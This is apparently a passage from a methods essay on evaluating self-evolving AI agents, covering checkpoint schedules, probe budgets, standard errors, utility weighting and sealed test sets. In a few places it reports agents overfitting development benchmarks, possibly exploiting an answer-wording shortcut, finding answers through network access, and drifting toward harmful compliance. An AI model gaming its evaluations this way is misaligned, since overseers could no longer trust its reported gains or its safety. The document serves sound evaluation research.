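The loop builds each new version from the one with the highest utility so far, so version 14 probably descends from a version earlier than 13. The drop at version 13 therefore need not mean that the agent lost an ability. Testing versions in order of creation shows what the loop produces, including failures, while testing only the final agent and its ancestors shows how that agent developed. A drop along that lineage is much better evidence of forgetting.

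Chen and colleagues ask researchers who claim accumulating gains to set the audit schedule in advance, so that they can't end the curve where the results look best. One system they describe, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after one more. The argument for a flexible schedule is that a test just after a large edit is more informative than one when little is changing.

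An evaluator can save every version, test on the fixed schedule, and go back and test other saved versions if a result looks odd. Saving a skill file takes almost no compute compared with testing it. The evaluator should rerun the no-update baseline alongside any later tests, in case the hosted model has changed.

The checkpoints can be unevenly spaced. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, most of the rise in harmful compliance came early, which favours frequent early checks, such as at updates 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. But Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was stable until round 60, so widening gaps between checkpoints could have delayed detection of its collapse considerably.

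### Which abilities to probe

Testing only the ability that the agent is supposed to gain measures that ability as precisely as the budget allows, but losses tend to appear in other abilities. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, whose error rate on its feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4, and it got worse on three of the seven in the last round.

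With a fixed number of probes, testing more abilities makes the estimate for each one less precise. Dividing 50 probes evenly among five abilities leaves ten for each, and a success rate near 50% on ten probes has a standard error of 16 points. Ten probes would still reveal a drop from 80% to 20%, but not one from 80% to 70%. A reasonable compromise is to use most of the probes on the claimed ability and a few on each of the others that users depend on, including refusing harmful requests.

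Probes that the agent nearly always solves at the start can reveal damage but hardly any gain, and the reverse is true of probes that it nearly always fails. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* also ran its loop on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. One of its models, o3-mini, already scored 87% and 79% on these without any agent around it, and the loop produced little improvement.

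### What 3,000 evaluations buy

Suppose an evaluator tests 10 checkpoints on 50 probes, in 3 full runs of the loop, for both the evolving agent and a no-update baseline. That takes 10 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 3,000 evaluations. At about $2 per problem, the average in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, they would cost about $6,000. For comparison, the whole 15-round run in that paper cost about $7,000.

Each of the resulting 60 scores is still rough. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so two equally good agents could easily score 10 points apart.

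It is tempting to pool the three runs, count 150 tasks and report a standard error of 4 points. But the runs all use the same 50 probes, and if these happen to suit the agent, they suit it every time. For n probes and R runs,

variance of the average score = τ²/R + V/n + W/(n × R)

Here τ is again the standard deviation of true ability between runs, V is the variance in difficulty between probes, and W is the remaining variance due to chance in a single attempt. Adding runs shrinks the first and last terms but does not change V/n.

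Suppose the agent solves half of the probes 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and all runs produce equally good agents. Then V is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The standard error is 7.1 points with one run and 6.2 with three, and it approaches 5.7 as more runs are added. Using a different set of 50 probes in each of the three runs would reduce it to 4.1 with the same number of evaluations, but would make the runs harder to compare.

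Testing the evolving agent and the baseline on the same probes cancels much of this error, because hard probes are hard for both, but some remains because the measured gain still depends on which probes were chosen. If the updates make 10 of the 50 probes reliably solvable and change nothing else, every rerun will show a gain of 20 points. Another 50 probes from the same source could easily have included seven such probes, or thirteen, and the gain would then have been 14 or 26 points.

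The same budget also allows fewer checkpoints with more probes at each. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for one agent in one run, assuming a 50% success rate and independent errors between tests.

| Checkpoints | Probes at each | One score | Gain from first to last | Gain from a straight line through all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 500 | 2.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 250 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
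| 4 | 125 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

If progress is steady, fitting a line to the ten less precise scores recovers much of the lost precision. Interpreting individual rises and falls is risky, because even an agent that never changed would show an average gap of about 22 points between the highest and lowest of its ten scores, compared with 9 points for four scores.

However, widely spaced checkpoints can miss real events. In a run of 27 updates, ten evenly spaced checkpoints are three updates apart and four are nine apart. If an ability disappears for five updates and then returns, at least one of the ten checkpoints will fall in that period, but one of the four will do so only five times in nine. The number of probes also matters, because a 20-point loss is just two standard errors when each score comes from 50 probes.

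An evaluator can therefore make better use of a budget by testing some checkpoints more thoroughly than others. A first pass with few probes per checkpoint can locate a possible peak or loss, and a few hundred new probes on the checkpoints around it can then show whether it is real. The second pass needs new probes because the evaluator chose those checkpoints for their extreme scores, which may be partly due to chance.

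### How many full reruns

Adding probes does not reduce τ²/R. If agents from separate runs differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of at least 2.9. Published results give good reason to expect such differences. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, so a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to poor later suggestions. Chen and colleagues also cite MedForge-RSI, whose developers fixed their configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate.

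Three gains in three runs are weak evidence that a loop helps reliably, because a loop that helps only half the time would produce that result one time in eight. It would produce five gains in five runs one time in 32. But each rerun of a loop like the coding agent's costs thousands of dollars, and someone who wants to deploy one finished agent learns more about it from extra probes than from reruns, which create different agents.

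### Mean or worst case

An agent's lowest score matters most to an operator who cannot undo the agent's mistakes, but it depends on the number of tests. For an agent that never changes, the lowest of ten scores, each from 50 probes, is on average 11 points below its true ability, while the lowest of four scores, each from 125 probes, is 5 points below. Subtracting the baseline's lowest score removes much of this bias if the baseline takes the same number of tests.

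The choice of cutoff also affects the result. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, SkillOpt's retention loss exceeded the baseline's by 5.2 in the worst tenth of comparisons and by 2.8 in the worst fifth, so an author who chose the cutoff after seeing both could nearly double or halve the reported effect. Rare events also drive the average here, since the worst tenth contributes 0.520 of the 0.528 difference in mean loss. Three full runs are too few to calculate a worst tenth, so an evaluator can only report the lowest result.

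### One number or several

A loop that picks a single version to build on needs a way to rank versions, such as a weighted sum. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* uses a utility that gives half the weight to success and a quarter each to low cost and speed, so saving $1 or 30 seconds per problem counts as much as solving another 5% of the problems. It halves the utility of any attempt that times out.

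Here are two invented agents that evolved from the same starting agent.

| | Starting agent | Thorough agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| File conversions solved | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| Average success | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Cost per problem | $4 | $5 | $1 |
| Time per problem | 150 s | 180 s | 60 s |
| Utility, weights 50/25/25 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Utility, weights 80/10/10 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

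The quick agent scores higher with the published weights, but the thorough agent scores higher when success counts for 80%; the ranking flips when success counts for two-thirds. The quick agent also outscores the starting agent with either set of weights, so a plot of this utility would show improvement while the agent lost about half of its ability to convert files.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real run. Version 14 had the run's highest SWE-bench score (53%, compared with 44% for version 12), but version 12 was cheaper and faster. A rough calculation from the published averages, weighting the four benchmarks equally and ignoring timeouts, gives version 14 a utility of 0.657 and version 12 a utility of 0.670. Version 4 more than doubled the first agent's SWE-bench score but had a lower utility (0.573 compared with 0.593) because it cost more, took longer and did worse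 on another benchmark.

Reporting the parts separately lets readers apply their own prices, but it also gives authors more results to choose from. Lin and colleagues report eight measures in their main results, and three methods each come first on at least one. Authors can solve most of this problem by naming the main measure in advance and publishing all the others.

Setting limits on some measures is often better than combining them all in a weighted score. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal as the highest success rate achievable within a token budget without doing worse than the original harness on validation tasks. Their limit of 110,000 tokens per task rules out the free rewrite, even though it solved one more task with Flash. Choosing the limit still takes judgement, but under this approach token savings cannot offset a lost ability.

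### When the probes become targets

Suppose the developers of the quick agent reject the update because of the file-conversion result. That decision is sensible, but it turns the file-conversion probes into development tasks. The next version that passes them may have recovered the ability, or it may have passed by chance after several others failed.

Process measures can reward the wrong behaviour. A loop can minimise forgetting by never changing the agent, and an agent can improve its backward transfer by learning each task badly at first. Evaluators can detect both problems by also reporting the score on newly learned tasks.

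Chen and colleagues collect examples of the gap that selection can create between development scores and performance elsewhere. RRSI, a method for evolving harnesses, reached its highest development score, 92.8, when its developers removed its safeguards against overfitting. The evolved harness averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar benchmarks, within a point of the original harness. In 24 of the 114 eligible studies in the census, development gains carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. The true number may be higher, because most of the studies did not report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal a difference.

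Ignoring the probes would waste useful warnings, especially about safety. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests adding safety tests to the loop's benchmarks so that a version must pass them before it can produce the next one. This could make the agent safer, but the developers would then need other safety tests to check whether it did.

Sealed probes are those whose results reach neither the loop nor anyone who makes choices for it until the run is over. Repeated testing is compatible with this. The evaluator can test all ten saved checkpoints after the run, and the results cannot have influenced it. The difficulties come from outside the run:

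- Researchers who see the results will use them to design their next method, so the probes are no longer sealed for that method.
- An agent with network access or a repository's full history may find the answers, which is why Shah and Kathrotia remove both.
- An operator who has to stop a harmful agent cannot wait until the end to look.

Even a bare decision to keep or reject a candidate reveals some information about the probes used to test it. With eight candidates per round, ten rounds allow about 3.5 billion different sequences of decisions. Sun and colleagues address this in REUSE by requiring stronger evidence as the run goes on. They also show that some tightening of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules, so a fixed set of probes becomes less useful the more it is used. REUSE keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement, which is available to auditors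 but hidden from the improver.

Using a new set of probes in each round prevents any one set from becoming less informative through repeated use, but a higher score may only mean that the new set is easier. Testing the previous checkpoint or the baseline on each new set corrects for differences in difficulty but requires extra evaluations. Ten rounds of 50 probes also require 500 comparable tasks, which may not exist for specialised work.

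Comparing scores on a reused probe set and a sealed one directly measures how much reuse inflates the results. If the score rises by 15 points on the probes that guide the loop and by 4 on the sealed ones, about 11 points of the apparent gain do not carry over. Only 10 of the 90 studies in the census report development and audit scores for the same rounds.

### Leaving the path free

A developer might object that evaluators should fix the conditions, leave the process to the agent and judge the result. Open-Ended Optimization, a Microsoft Research method described in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, applies that principle to building agents. A fixed "contract" sets the objective, the starting skill, the data, the permitted operations, the budget and the grader. Within the contract, an optimizer model decides what evidence to gather, how to rewrite the skill, which version to return and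 when to stop. The returned skill is then scored once on a sealed set of tasks.

The comparison methods were SkillOpt, which prescribes stages and small edits, and GEPA, which prescribes an evolutionary search. With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* reports 12 wins for the free method, one tie and one loss of 0.21 points. The free method used a median of 34% of SkillOpt's budget for running the agent on tasks, though it slightly exceeded the budget for optimizer tokens in three of eight settings. Rewriting the skill once, without testing it, did not reproduce the gains. On LiveMathematicianBench, that single rewrite lowered both agents' scores by 3 to 4 points, while the free method raised them by 30 and 35.

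Each score comes from one run, and many of the wins are small. The published rates of agreement between the final skills allow a check of the seven wins over SkillOpt, and only two exceed two standard errors of the difference, one on SearchQA and one on LiveMathematicianBench. On OfficeQA, both wins amount to four questions out of 172. Seven wins without a loss would still be unlikely if the methods were equally good. The largest leads, 19 points over SkillOpt and 28 over GEPA, are on LiveMathematicianBench, where Zeng and colleagues found that the wording of an answer option gave away many of the answers. The free method may have been better at finding that shortcut.

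The free method also helped only when the optimizer was a strong model. With the mid-sized Qwen3.5-27B as the optimizer, SkillOpt beat the free method by 9.7 points on LiveMathematicianBench and 3.5 on SearchQA. The small Qwen3.5-4B could not produce any valid actions under the free method.

These comparisons test whether a framework should prescribe the steps by which a self-evolving agent improves, not whether a final score is enough to evaluate the agent. Every method received the same kind of evaluation, so the experiment could not compare different kinds. Evaluating an optimizer's steps also doesn't restrict them, because evaluators can test its saved versions afterwards.

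*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* uses logs to reconstruct how the skills changed. The free method made larger edits than SkillOpt in all eight settings and later rewrote more of what it had added. Yet differences in the final skills' wording were only weakly related to differences in which questions they solved (a rank correlation of 0.31). The paper concludes that evaluators need both process diagnostics and results for individual items.

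As the objection says, large edits and reversals are not faults in themselves. Nobody used the intermediate skills in these experiments, so a sealed final test was the right way to choose between methods. But when an agent learns while serving customers, those customers have to deal with every intermediate version.

### What to report

The standards proposed in 2026 agree on most points. Chen and colleagues organise theirs by claim, and Shah and Kathrotia add separate cost reporting, a second model family and tests with each evolved part switched off. Neither standard lists retention or harm during the run, so those two rows are based instead on the experiments of Lin and colleagues and the studies of misevolution.

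| What to report | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| What persists between tasks, what stayed fixed, and which kinds of task the result covers | Any claim |
| The tasks and graders used for choices and for the audit, and how the authors chose the reported checkpoint | The final agent is better |
| The cost of the search and the running cost per attempted and per solved task, with retries by the original agent at an equal budget | The updates are worth their cost |
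| Results with a second model family and with each evolved part switched off | The gain carries over, and a particular part causes it |
| Development and audit scores at checkpoints fixed in advance | Gains accumulate |
| Scores for each ability over time, with the baseline's | Earlier abilities survive |
| The number of full runs, the spread of their audited gains and the quantity estimated | The loop works repeatedly |
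| A swap test with its starting agents, budgets and uncertainty | The improver is better |
| Repeated swap tests, the quantity said to grow and the total cost | Gains compound |
| Every change to the grader and every human repair, with scores on a fixed reference before and after a grader change | Scores from different rounds are comparable |
| Safety tests at checkpoints and a count of harmful actions during the run | The agent stayed safe while it evolved |

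Only 6 of the 90 studies in the census combine audits over several rounds, audited reruns and a comparison at an equal budget. Authors who lack the resources for one of these can narrow their claim instead. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest that a study without reruns should present its result as a finding about one run.
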